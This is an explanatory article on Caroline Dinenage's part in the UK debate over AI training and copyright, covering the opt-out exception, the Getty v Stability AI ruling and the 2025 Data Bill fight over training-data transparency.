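# Caroline Dinenage on AI, copyright and transparency for the creative industries

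## Dinenage's career and the copyright dispute she entered

Dame Caroline Dinenage is a British Conservative politician who has been the MP for Gosport, in Hampshire, since 2010. In May 2023 MPs elected her chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which scrutinises government policy in those areas. She had given evidence to it as a minister in 2021, when it was called the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. As chair, she has sided with writers, musicians, film-makers and publishers in their dispute with artificial intelligence (AI) companies. These companies train their models on huge quantities of text, music and pictures, much of it under copyright, and creators complain that nobody asked them or paid them. Dinenage opposes an opt-out exception, a change to copyright law that would let developers train on any work whose owner had not reserved the rights. She also wants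 the law to make developers disclose what they train on.

### Minister for Digital and Culture

Dinenage came to the subject as a former minister. Her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) lists junior posts in education and in work and pensions, two years as a health and social care minister, and then her term as Minister of State for Digital and Culture from February 2020 to September 2021. Her responsibilities in that last post included online harms, digital skills, the creative industries, libraries, museums and heritage. The notice that Caroline Dinenage (2020) put on her website when she took the post added "Digital and Tech Policy", so her brief nominally covered both sides of the later dispute.

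The business department and its agency, the Intellectual Property Office, were responsible for copyright, not Dinenage. When an MP asked about intellectual property law and AI in June 2021, the business minister Amanda Solloway replied, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records.

Her own record on AI and creators from those nineteen months is thin. In February 2021 she and Solloway signed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers data sharing, ethics, jobs, regulators, autonomous weapons and visas for researchers but does not mention copyright or creative work. An answer she gave MPs in December 2020 was about university conversion courses in data science and AI. It would be harsh to hold this against her, because ChatGPT, which brought the dispute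 to wide public attention, did not appear until November 2022. The government had, however, already asked in 2020 how AI might affect intellectual property.

Dinenage's earlier comments on creators' pay seem inconsistent with her later position. On 22 March 2021 she gave evidence to the committee she now chairs, which was then investigating music streaming. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked her whether it was fair that session musicians earn nothing when a song streams, though they do when it plays on the radio. She acknowledged the disparity but declined to call it fair or unfair. When another member pressed her on the share that record labels keep, she said she would love the industry to settle the matter around a table "rather than expecting there to be some Government mandate on this". She added that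 ministers would rarely intervene so far in an industry without "compelling evidence of almost market failure", but she was happy for the competition regulator to take a look.

She was similarly cautious about the European Union's new copyright directive, which the UK had chosen not to adopt. She told the committee that parts of the music business supported it but the film industry and some technology firms did not, and that the European Parliament had added the articles on fair pay late and without an impact assessment. She planned to watch how the directive worked in other countries.

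By 2024 she was asking ministers what they would do once a voluntary deal had failed, and by 2025 she was backing legislation. Her position had changed, but in 2021 she had already said government intervention should be reserved for markets that did not work. She came to think the market for AI training material was one of them.

### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a small cross-party group of backbench MPs that follows the work of one government department. The whole House elects most of the chairs by secret ballot. Dinenage won hers in 2023 with 198 of 383 votes, beating Damian Collins and Damian Green, who had both led the committee before. She kept the post unopposed after Labour won the July 2024 general election. An opposition MP can chair such a committee because the parties share out the chairs between them. By late 2026 six of the eleven members were Labour,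 so the committee needed Labour votes to criticise a Labour minister.

The streaming inquiry was a typical example. The committee questioned artists, companies and ministers, collected written submissions and published a report on 15 July 2021. The report concluded that artists must have a legal right to a fairer share of streaming revenue, according to WiredGov's *MPs call for a ‘complete reset’ of music streaming* (2021). This was very nearly the mandate Dinenage had resisted in March. By convention the government replies in writing to every report, normally within two months. It replied to this one on 22 September, a week after Dinenage had left the department.

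A committee cannot make law or oblige a minister to accept its recommendations. It can also struggle to get information. Julian Knight, who chaired the streaming inquiry, complained that YouTube had appeared before the committee and refused to say exactly what it paid for streams. Other witnesses may not appear at all. Chris Bryant, the minister who later handled AI and copyright for Labour, told MPs in May 2025 that the Committee of Privileges had written a report under his chairmanship on how to make witnesses appear, and that the House had yet to discuss it.

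That leaves influence, chiefly through publicity and a claim on ministers' attention in debates, which can be useful. Bryant said in June 2025 that some of the government's commitments during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the Data Act) had "sprung directly" from the committee's requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), which collects Dinenage's contributions to the debates.

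### Copying, mining and crawling

Under UK copyright law, anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the owner's permission unless a specific exception applies. Training an AI model involves copying, because a developer has to gather the works before a computer can analyse them. Lawyers call this text and data mining, a term that also covers uses unrelated to AI, such as a scientist searching thousands of journal articles for mentions of a protein.

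Parliament created an exception for text and data mining in 2014 and kept it narrow. As the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) explains, it covers only non-commercial research, and the researcher must already have lawful access to the material, for instance through a subscription. Within those limits it is quite strong. A publisher cannot use a contract to forbid the mining. A company building a commercial product gets no help from it, and has to find another route:

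- use works whose copyright has expired;
- rely on a separate exception for temporary copies, which applies only where the copy has no independent economic significance;
- obtain a licence, which may or may not cost money.

On this reading, a commercial developer that trains a model by copying protected works in the UK without a licence will usually infringe copyright. Developers dispute how the law applies, and many train their models in other countries, under different rules.

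Web crawlers do most of the copying. A crawler is a program that requests a web page, saves its contents and follows its links to other pages, repeating the process many thousands of times. Search engines have used crawlers for decades to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to build training sets.

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt, kept at a standard address on the site, to list the parts of the site that particular crawlers, or all of them, should not visit. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows it, but nothing in the technology forces it to, and a crawler that ignores the file receives the page like any other visitor. The file also applies only to the site it is on. A photographer can use it to tell crawlers to stay off her own site, but it does not cover the copy of her picture on a client's site, or copies that a developer took before she wrote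 the file.

### The exception the Conservatives proposed

Dinenage's own party made the first serious attempt to loosen these rules. In October 2021, the month after she left office, Boris Johnson's government opened a consultation on AI and intellectual property, with several options for text and data mining. The government announced its choice on 28 June 2022. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining*, described it as the most permissive option, allowing anyone to mine for commercial purposes and giving owners no way to opt out.

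Ministers presented the change as modest. The UK Government (2022) explained that rights holders would still control access to their works and could charge for it, losing only the ability to charge extra for mining. But the right to mine was nearly everything of value to an AI developer. A firm with one paid subscription to a publisher's archive could have trained on all of it without paying more, and an owner whose work was free to read online would have had nothing left to sell to AI developers.

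Opposition came quickly, some of it from the government's own benches. About a week after the announcement, John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, asked the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, whether she knew of the "deep concern across the creative industries". The government dropped the plan in early 2023 and turned to negotiation, but creators were slow to believe it. In November 2023 the Scottish National Party MP Stuart McDonald reminded the Commons that the committee, by then under Dinenage, had called for ministers to abandon the exception, and he asked for a promise not to exempt AI data mining from copyright. Whittingdale, who was by then a minister again, did not explicitly give that promise. He pointed to talks between rights owners and technology platforms, and said the Intellectual Property Office was clear that mining without a licence or an exception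 infringed copyright (Whittingdale, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### The working group and the argument over who ended it

Those talks took place in a working group that the Intellectual Property Office had convened to get AI firms and rights holders to agree a voluntary code of practice. By early 2024, the group had finished without agreeing one.

Dinenage raised the failure in the Commons on 22 February 2024, in an exchange reprinted in Streetguide's *AI* (2024). She said the group's "inability" to agree a code fuelled concerns that the status quo was working only for the developers, and asked how the government would make sure that creators were paid. Lucy Frazer, then culture secretary, replied that the end of the working group was "absolutely not the end of our work" and promised a focus on transparency from developers. Bryant, then in opposition, called the answer a load of hot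 air and reminded Frazer that she had said in June 2023 that legislation was possible if the code failed. No legislation followed before the Conservatives lost office in July 2024.

MPs argued again over who was to blame on 10 June 2025, the day before both Houses agreed the final text of the Data Act. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, was criticising Labour's handling of copyright when Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party interrupted. "The last Government did not do anything on this issue," Wishart said, because they had not understood it and did not care. Dinenage replied that "mass amnesia" was spreading through the chamber, since the last government had set up a working group. Westminster Brief (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, then said, "They cancelled it," and Dinenage answered, "No, the AI companies walked away."

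Wishart's claim was wrong as worded, because Conservative ministers consulted, announced an exception, dropped it and then convened talks. If he meant that creators had nothing to show for this, he was right, because it produced neither a code nor a law. Dinenage's reply also left out the most awkward fact, that her party's boldest move in government on AI and copyright was to propose giving developers more than Labour later would.

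Her claim that the companies walked away is harder to confirm. The group clearly existed and failed, but in February 2024, soon after the events, she spoke of its inability to agree and did not mention a walkout. A week before the clash with Wishart, she told MPs that it "fell into abeyance because the AI companies did not engage", which is a milder charge than walking out. Frazer had spoken only of the group's "conclusion", which fits Kyle's version as well as Dinenage's. The safest reading is that the talks broke down and each side has since blamed the other.

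Later in the same debate, Dinenage argued that talks of this kind collapse because the status quo suits developers acting in bad faith, who think they have nothing to lose. Her account of their incentives is persuasive, since a firm already training on a work for free gains little from a code that would make it pay, but it does not show what happened in the talks. It also explains why she expected so little from the new working groups that Labour was proposing. A week earlier, she had asked Bryant whether the technology companies would turn up this time, and he told her, "We will make sure that they engage."

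### Labour's four options

Labour had by then made its own attempt at the problem, opening a ten-week consultation on 17 December 2024. Bryant introduced it to the Commons the next day. In his statement, reprinted in Streetguide's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said the status quo could not continue because neither side could wait for the courts and voluntary co-operation would not be enough. He wanted to combine more openness from developers, a workable system for owners to reserve their rights, and an exception for mining works whose owners had not done so. He said the package would not go ahead without a technical means of reserving rights. He had spent part of the previous weekend posing online as various musicians and artists to see how an owner might reserve their rights, and had found it "phenomenally difficult and complicated".

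The consultation document numbered its four options from zero:

- Option 0: leave copyright law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case.
- Option 2: create a broad exception for text and data mining, with no opt-out for owners.
- Option 3, which the government preferred: create an exception that does not apply where owners have reserved their rights, and require developers to be more transparent.

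## The opt-out exception: her case against it and the case for it

Dinenage was arguing against exceptions for AI training before Labour published its four options. In its 2023 report on AI and creative technology, published within six months of her election as chair, the committee called on ministers to abandon a broad exception for text and data mining. The Conservatives had already dropped their plan early that year, so the recommendation required little change from them and served mainly as a warning against trying again.

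In October 2024, two months before Labour's consultation opened, she wrote to the new government that a "blanket copyright exemption" for AI mining would be "disastrous". The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a trade body for magazine publishers that had been lobbying her office, published extracts in *Parliamentary committee chair warns against copyright exemptions for AI*. An exemption, she wrote, would let developers scrape creative work without permission or payment and then compete with the people who made it. She thought ministers needed only to make technology companies disclose the works they train on, and the two sides could then negotiate a price.

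The term "blanket exemption" describes Option 2, the exception without an opt-out, better than it describes Option 3, the version with an opt-out that ministers came to prefer. Dinenage has treated the two as nearly the same because she does not believe creators could use the opt-out.

She took this up with ministers again on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. UK Parliament's *AI and copyright* (2025) lists a letter to Peter Kyle and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, from her and Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Onwurah's committee scrutinises the department that was most eager for AI growth, so ministers could not easily dismiss the letter as special pleading for the arts.

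### Her argument and her figures

Dinenage put her case most fully on 23 April 2025 in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without voting. Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reprints the speech. Together with what she told the Commons a month later, it makes an argument in four steps:

1. UK law already forbids commercial training on protected work without a licence, so Parliament has no gap to fill.
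2. An opt-out is "utterly unworkable", and experience abroad has proved it.
3. The creative industries grew because a strong copyright regime let owners control and sell their work, and weakening it would damage a sector that is succeeding.
4. AI companies need that work and can pay for it, so AI can grow under the present law.

Her figures for the sector are close to the official ones, but rounded up. She valued the creative industries at £130 billion in April and counted 2.5 million workers in May. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) gives £124 billion and 2.4 million for 2023. She also said in February that the sector was worth ten times as much as the AI industry, and the official estimate for AI in 2024, £11.8 billion, supports this. But the comparison favours her case because ministers expect the largest gains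 from AI to come from its use in other businesses, which the AI sector's own output doesn't include.

To show that creators are not luddites, she cited a 2023 Deloitte survey in which 74% of digital artists and 67% of film and motion creatives already used AI. Both groups do much of their work on computers, so the figures are a poor guide to AI use among novelists or session musicians. An artist who uses an AI tool may still object to a company training one on her pictures.

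### The joint hearing of 4 February 2025

Three weeks before the joint letter, the two committees had questioned six witnesses about the second step, whether opting out could work. Onwurah chaired the first half and Dinenage the second. The committees had also invited Google and OpenAI, but both said they could not take part in a public session while the consultation was open. Onwurah said the committees "chose not to press them". The companies' excuse was weak, since the PPA sent its chief executive while it was still preparing its own response to the consultation.

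According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's transcript, the first panel consisted of Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 young companies; James Smith, whose firm Human Native AI runs a marketplace where developers can license data; and Sebastian Posth, founder of the rights-management platform Liccium.

Posth described the most developed alternative to robots.txt. An owner can write "no AI training" into a picture file, but the label often disappears when people share the file online. Posth had helped to create the International Standard Content Code, which the International Organization for Standardization published in May 2024, to get round this. It works in three stages:

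- Software calculates a short code from the content of the file itself, so that anyone holding the same or a similar file gets the same or a similar code.
- The owner publishes the code in a public registry with a digitally signed statement of what others may do with the work.
- A developer calculates the code for each file it plans to train on and looks up the owner's terms.

The owner can change the terms later, and the new terms apply to copies already in circulation. Posth wanted a network of linked registries because he doubted that British publishers, Italian publishers and American record labels would ever agree on a single registry.

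The system depends on developers choosing to check for opt-outs. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that everything he had heard relied on good faith, and asked how anyone could enforce it. Posth answered that the codes would also let others monitor whether a developer had respected an opt-out, but that works only if the developer discloses which codes it has used. Smith worried about the rights holders who would have to opt out, because many creative businesses have little technical expertise and some have archives going back centuries. Ali objected to what it would cost start-ups to keep checking whether owners had changed their minds.

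Onwurah asked for a yes or no on whether developers could ever identify every creative work going into a language model. Ali said no. Smith and Posth, who both ran companies selling services in this area, said yes, but neither gave a date when the Labour MP Paul Waugh asked how soon a robust system could be ready. Smith said it depended on what ministers required of the system. Posth said the technology was "at an early stage, to be honest". The timing mattered because Bryant had made the exception conditional on a technical solution.

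This evidence supports Dinenage if she meant that no adequate opt-out existed in 2025, but her claim that experience abroad had proved the idea unworkable is too strong. The European Union has had an exception with an opt-out for several years, and the PPA's chief executive, Sajeeda Merali, told the hearing that Europeans had struggled to make it practical. But the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the European courts are still working out what the law means.

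Dinenage questioned the witnesses from the technology side in the first session. Ali had argued that Britain must compete with the United States, where developers rely on "fair use", a doctrine that allows copying without permission if a court finds the use fair. Dinenage replied that fair use "is not settled in the US", which was why there were so many lawsuits. Ali said the American administration was unlikely to become more restrictive. That was probably true, but it did not address how the courts would rule.

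A later US ruling supports Dinenage on this point. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Thomson Reuters' material, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported. The decision shows that American law does not permit all AI training on copyrighted material, though it may not help a novelist whose book trained a chatbot, because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters.

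She then asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model, she said, had just wiped a combined trillion dollars off technology shares. OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its intellectual property. Dinenage asked Smith to what extent this was "karma". He called it a difficult point and said that more AI companies meant more customers for creators' data. She asked Ali whether OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over infringement, borrowing a phrase that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had used about open-sourcing its technology. Ali declined to speak for OpenAI but said DeepSeek had shown British founders that they could build models cheaply. Onwurah then asked everyone to return to the technology.

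These questions produced very little, though the irony was fair. Dinenage was less careful with it in April, when she said that DeepSeek had exploited OpenAI's "open-source model", although Altman had admitted that OpenAI was not open enough.

### What the publishers and the composer said

Max Richter, the composer and pianist, told the second panel that AI companies had already "hoovered up" all music. He could not find out who had used his, but he said existing music models could easily produce a piece that sounded uncannily like him. He wanted an opt-in, because an opt-out leaves each artist to police multibillion-dollar companies whose methods keep changing. He would not be "massively opposed" to joining a scheme that valued the work properly. He said that over half of Britain's professional musicians earn £14,000 a year or less and have no room to lose income.

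Merali and Matt Rogerson, policy director of the Financial Times, were at least as worried about what happens after training. AI search services fetch current articles and summarise them, so readers have no need to visit the publisher's site, where it earns money from advertising and subscriptions. Rogerson said that Google and Microsoft were selling AI developers access to their search indexes, and that none of the money reached the publishers. A publisher that wants to appear in search results has to let both companies copy its pages. Merali's members got most of their traffic from Google search, and did not know whether refusing Google's AI would lower their rankings. For them, the problem with an opt-out was as much commercial as technical, and Posth's codes would not solve it.

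Neither was hostile to AI. The Financial Times had been the first UK publisher to license its journalism to OpenAI. Rogerson complained that the consultation lacked the option of keeping the law and adding transparency, which he wanted and Dinenage had asked for in October. He also said that technology companies had "collapsed" the earlier working group. His account supports her later claim that they walked away, though it comes from the side opposite them in those talks.

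### The case for changing the law

Replying to Dinenage's April speech, Bryant began his argument with creators who have no lawyers, many of whom, he said, had written to him unsure where they stood. Getty Images, the picture agency, could go to court to enforce its rights, but an illustrator who posts her work online to attract commissions cannot afford to. Robots.txt does not help her either, because she does not want to disappear from the internet. Bryant agreed that the right tool did not yet exist. "But why do we not make it happen?" he asked, and suggested that Britain could lead the world if it managed this in 12 to 18 months.

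He was right that a legal right is of little use to someone who cannot enforce it, but the remedy does not obviously need an exception. Parliament could require developers to respect a simple reservation tool while still requiring permission for everything else. The illustrator would then lose nothing if she never used the tool.

Kyle made a blunter case on 22 May 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Dinenage had accused ministers of inventing uncertainty as an excuse to undermine copyright. Kyle replied that he had not used the word "uncertainty". He said existing law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose", because creators had suffered all their losses to AI models while it was in force. This is awkward for Dinenage, who has to explain why a law she considers clear and excellent failed to prevent what she calls theft. She answers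 that the law is sound but poorly enforced, because owners cannot sue over copying they don't know about.

The Startup Coalition wanted to go further than ministers and preferred Option 2. Ali told the joint hearing that founders compare Britain with the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel when they decide where to build a company. Large developers can pay for licences, but start-ups that cannot are shut out. The Coalition later told the government that AI models "will still be trained on UK data" whatever rights owners reserved, and that Britain would only miss the economic benefit. If that is correct, refusing an exception would lose Britain investment and barely help creators.

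Rogerson replied that a blanket exception would not favour British start-ups, since the largest American companies could use it too. He also thought lobbyists exaggerated how permissive other countries are. He had a point about Japan, where, according to the UK government, official guidance excludes generating material similar to protected works and using works behind technical restrictions such as robots.txt. Singapore is closer to Ali's description, since its exception covers commercial training, and even pirated copies if the developer did not know they were pirated.

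It is doubtful that changing the law would bring much investment. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found "only limited evidence" that weaker copyright would significantly expand the AI sector, and the government conceded in March 2026 that it was also uncertain. Developers also consider energy costs and computing power when choosing a location. This supports Dinenage's fourth step only partly, because weak evidence that reform would help does not show that the present law does no harm.

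Both creators and technology companies pointed out a further difficulty with Option 3. If opting out is easy, owners will reserve most of the valuable work and developers will gain little from the exception, which is why several large developers opposed the option. If opting out is hard, the people with the least time and money will fail to do it, and the result will look like Option 2. Developers wanted signals that a crawler could read on the spot, while owners wanted a reservation to cover every copy of a work. OpenAI warned that the owners' version would mean a fresh legal review before each training run. Ministers had promised creators more control and developers more access, and better software would not have removed that conflict. This seems to me a better reason to call the option unworkable than the state of the technology, which Dinenage's critics could hope to improve.

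### Is commercial training on UK works illegal?

Dinenage told Kyle in the same exchange that the law held "no uncertainty", and that training a commercial generative model on British copyright works "is illegal in the UK". Importantly, her statement doesn't cover whether such training is legal in other countries.

She is broadly right about training in Britain, since training involves copying and the exceptions to copyright are narrow. Some developers have cited the exceptions for temporary copies and for non-commercial research, but the conditions on both make them a poor fit for a commercial model. No British court has yet ruled on the point.

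Most of the training that creators complain about happens outside the UK. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy decides whether the copy is lawful. If a company copies a British novel onto a server in California, an American court will apply American law, and the author's UK rights do not cover that copying.

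Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the dealer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model itself was such an article.

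Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a model, even one trained abroad, could in principle be an "article", but held that it could be an infringing article only if it contained or reproduced a copy of a work. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a model, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion's weights stored any of Getty's pictures. A model that had memorised its training material might still infringe.

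In her ruling of 16 December in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge had the order record that Getty fought the training claims up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided them. She also gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she called novel and important. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty could make it risky to offer some foreign-trained models in Britain, but it would not settle whether unlicensed training in Britain is lawful, because that claim is no longer in the case.

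So Dinenage's sentence is defensible as worded, but it covers much less than a listener might suppose. It also applies most directly to companies she was not complaining about. British start-ups often further train foreign models on specialist material, and the UK government observed that they are less able to move that work abroad. The present law therefore constrains small British developers more than large American ones. This gives the Startup Coalition a real grievance, even if a general exception is a clumsy way to address it.

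### How ministers dropped their preference

Kyle's answer on 22 May was already a partial retreat. He agreed that the law was certain, which gave up one of the reasons ministers had offered for changing it and left him arguing that it was out of date. By 10 September 2025 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, for which the Lords committee cites Nandy's evidence to Dinenage's committee that day.

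Only 3% of the consultation's 11,520 responses chose the government's own proposal. Option 1, which would require a licence in every case, was favoured by 81%, and another 10% wanted to leave the law alone. MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025) reported 88% support for Option 1, but that earlier count covered only the online survey. Officials later added the preferences of people who had replied by email.

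These percentages don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, most came from the creative side, and many used template answers circulated by campaigners. Many of the 81% were content with existing copyright law and picked Option 1 because they wanted transparency and better enforcement, which is much closer to Dinenage's position than the option's title suggests. The 3% is harder to discount, because an option designed as a compromise had failed to attract either side.

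On 18 March 2026 the government formally announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Ministers would gather more evidence and follow court cases in the United States and Europe before deciding on reform. They also declined, for now, to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because they feared developers would withdraw those models from Britain. Twelve days earlier the Lords committee had asked the government to rule out an opt-out exception, but the government did not do so.

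## Training-data transparency: the 2025 fight over the Data Bill

Dinenage thinks AI developers ignore copyright law, so keeping the law as it stands would not satisfy her. Her main demand is training-data transparency, a legal duty on developers to disclose which works they trained on and how they obtained them. She puts this first because copyright owners can do very little without it. A novelist who wants to sue has to show that a developer copied her book, and one who would rather sell a licence is in a weak position if she can't tell whether the developer already has the text. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins told the Commons in June 2025 that 77% of authors did not know whether AI developers had trained on their work, according to Hansard.

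Baroness Kidron, a film-maker and independent peer, led the campaign for disclosure in the House of Lords. *AI and Copyright* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, quotes her argument: "What you cannot see you cannot enforce." Disclosure would not give British authors a UK claim over training done abroad, but it could help them in a foreign court or in a negotiation.

### A bill about something else

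Kidron and her allies tried to put the duty into the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which ministers had written to deal with digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and schemes for sharing customer data between businesses. The Conservatives had twice introduced much the same bill before losing office. The Lords added Kidron's copyright clauses, but the government removed them in a Commons committee in March 2025.

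Bryant told MPs that the Bill had never been about AI or copyright, and that he wanted to legislate on the subject "in the round" instead of piecemeal. He had to explain repeatedly that it contained no opt-out exception for MPs to remove. But campaigners had no other bill to amend, and ministers would not say when they might introduce one. Kevin Brennan, who had questioned Dinenage about session musicians in 2021 and was now a Labour peer, compared the Bill to a bus that the government ought to board instead of waiting years for the next one.

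### Her speech of 7 May 2025

Collins put Kidron's clauses before the Commons again on 7 May. Dinenage spoke in favour of four of them and a separate Conservative clause (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)).

New clause 2 would have made operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models comply with UK copyright law if their services had links with the UK. Dinenage said it was "self-evident and incontrovertible" that they should. Bryant thought the clause pointless, since it required people to obey a law that already applied to them. Both understated its effect, because the text (Hansard, 2025) applied UK law "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. It would therefore have covered a model trained in California and offered to British customers, closing the gap that defeated Getty's training claim. Kyle made a better objection two weeks later,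 when he told MPs not to "kid ourselves that we can exercise extraterritorial reach". That is a serious difficulty with companies that have no British business, but less so with those that sell in the UK.

New clause 3 would have required crawler operators to publish each crawler's name, owner and purpose, who received its data, and whom to contact with a complaint. They would also have needed separate crawlers for search indexing, for training and for fetching pages to answer users' questions, and would have had to ensure that blocking one did not make a site harder to find in search results. Publishers had complained about this problem at the joint hearing. Dinenage added that some developers bought data from other firms that had ignored robots.txt, "to evade accusations of foul play".

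New clause 4 would have required developers to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the type and origin of their training data, how and when they got it, and information that could identify individual works. They would have had to update these disclosures every month. Dinenage said that transparency was "what we should all be focusing on", and that California had already introduced such rules without driving developers out of Silicon Valley.

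New clause 5 would have made the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, responsible for enforcement. The regulator could have demanded information, ordered companies to change their practices and fined them up to the maximum for data protection breaches, the higher of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Copyright owners could also have sued for damages if a developer failed to disclose. Dinenage thought enforcement by a regulator essential because most creators cannot afford to fight "billion-dollar big tech companies" in court. Bryant had told MPs when he opened the debate that the regulator had neither the skills nor the resources for the job, and that transparency rules without effective enforcement were "worse than useless". His point about resources was fair, though Parliament could have provided the money or chosen another regulator.

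The Conservatives' new clause 20 was much weaker than Dinenage made it sound. She said it would protect creators "by requiring a degree of transparency", but it put no duty on developers. Ministers would have had until 16 September 2025 to state how copyright law applied to AI and publish plans on transparency and on data access for start-ups. They would then have had to set a watermarking standard for licensed content by July 2026. The clause was closer to the government's proposals than to Kidron's.

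Bryant also argued that campaigners could not say the law was certain and still ask Parliament to change it. "Those two things cannot be true at the same time," he said. They can both be true, because the law can clearly forbid copying without helping owners find out who has copied their work. The Commons defeated Collins's attempt by 287 votes to 88, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. Complete Music Update's *UK’s Data Bill passes without creative industries’ demands* (2025) reported that MPs instead added a government promise of reports within a year on technical solutions, access to data, transparency and licensing.

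### Three amendments, each asking for less

When the two Houses disagree about a bill, it passes between them until they agree on the wording, a stage known as ping-pong. Kidron used this stage to reintroduce the disclosure proposal three times.

| Lords amendment | What it required | Lords vote in favour | Commons vote to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act, making developers name their crawlers and let owners identify every work used, with penalties | 272–125, 12 May | 297–168, 14 May |
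| 49D | Draft regulations within six months of the government's report, making developers tell owners which works they used and how they got them; enforcement optional | 289–118, 19 May | 195–124, 22 May |
| 49F | A ministerial statement and a draft transparency bill within three months of the government's report | 242–116, 2 June | 317–185, 3 June |

The full wording is in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The Lords figures come from UK Parliament's voting records for 12 May, 19 May and 2 June. The Commons figures come from Hansard and, for 22 May, Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 206* (2025).

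On 14 May Dinenage reminded Bryant that he had told her committee the day before that "you can't get premium content without paying for premium content." She said developers were scraping copyright works, and some were "feigning licensing negotiations" with the owners. Bryant stood by his remark but said 49B "would do nothing today, or indeed for a considerable number of months". He was right about the delay, but his own plan also allowed a year for reports and set no date for legislation.

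The Commons' official reason for rejecting 49B was financial privilege, not copyright. Financial privilege is the elected House's claim to the final say over public money, which goes back to resolutions of 1671 and 1678. The reason sent to the Lords, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was that 49B "would involve charges on public funds". This gave ministers a formal reason to refuse an amendment they already opposed. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party said he had never seen this done in almost a quarter of a century as an MP, and suspected a device to stop peers sending the amendment back. Bryant answered that the Chair decides whether an amendment engages privilege, on the clerks' advice, and that enforcement usually costs money. This is correct, but the Commons can waive its privilege, and the deputy speaker had told MPs that agreeing to 49B would do so.

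Peers then tried to remove the cost with Amendment 49D, which said only that the regulations "may" provide for enforcement, but the Chair ruled on 22 May that it still engaged financial privilege. According to Hansard, Kyle complained that day that the amendment "does not include powers of enforcement". The government had therefore rejected one version because enforcement would cost money and the next partly because it lacked enforcement. Kyle's better argument was that 49D would leave too much to whoever held his job, since a successor could use the powers quite differently.

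Dinenage told Kyle that a later bill would come too late for many creative workers. If ministers would not enforce copyright through this Bill, she asked, "how will they do it and when?" Kyle promised to act quickly but gave no date. He said he regretted how the consultation and the Bill had collided, and he announced expert working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

### "The biggest copyright heist in history"

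Dinenage had lost patience by 3 June, when Bryant gave way to her and she began, "If only I believed the Minister". She said copyright law was robust but developers were ignoring it, in what was "effectively the biggest copyright heist in history". She asked who was "really pulling the strings", and Bryant replied that nobody was pulling his strings.

The heist line is politically effective, but nobody has measured how much of the copying was unlawful, which varies by country. Kidron's amendment would have helped, because the first half of 49F required the minister to give a view on the scale of infringement, in the UK and abroad, and on what it cost the British economy.

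Bryant said the government would cover that half in its own report. He objected to the second half, the draft bill, on constitutional grounds. He argued that no Parliament can bind its successor, and said he could not think of any previous bill that had required a future bill and specified its contents. According to Hansard, Dinenage told him he was "dancing on the head of a pin", arguing that all legislation in some way binds those who come later.

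Her answer was imprecise, but she had the better case. 49F would have obliged a minister to publish a draft bill, but Parliament could have rejected the bill, and a later Parliament could have repealed the duty. Bryant was also wrong about the history. Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 required ministers to publish a draft bill on environmental principles within six months, and specified what it had to include, such as a public body with enforcement powers. Ministers published the draft that December.

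His practical objection, that publishing a draft bill first might delay the real one, was stronger. It would have been more persuasive if he had offered a date, but when asked for a timetable he said "as soon as possible". The Conservative MP Julian Smith predicted that both ministers would be promoted before any such bill became law.

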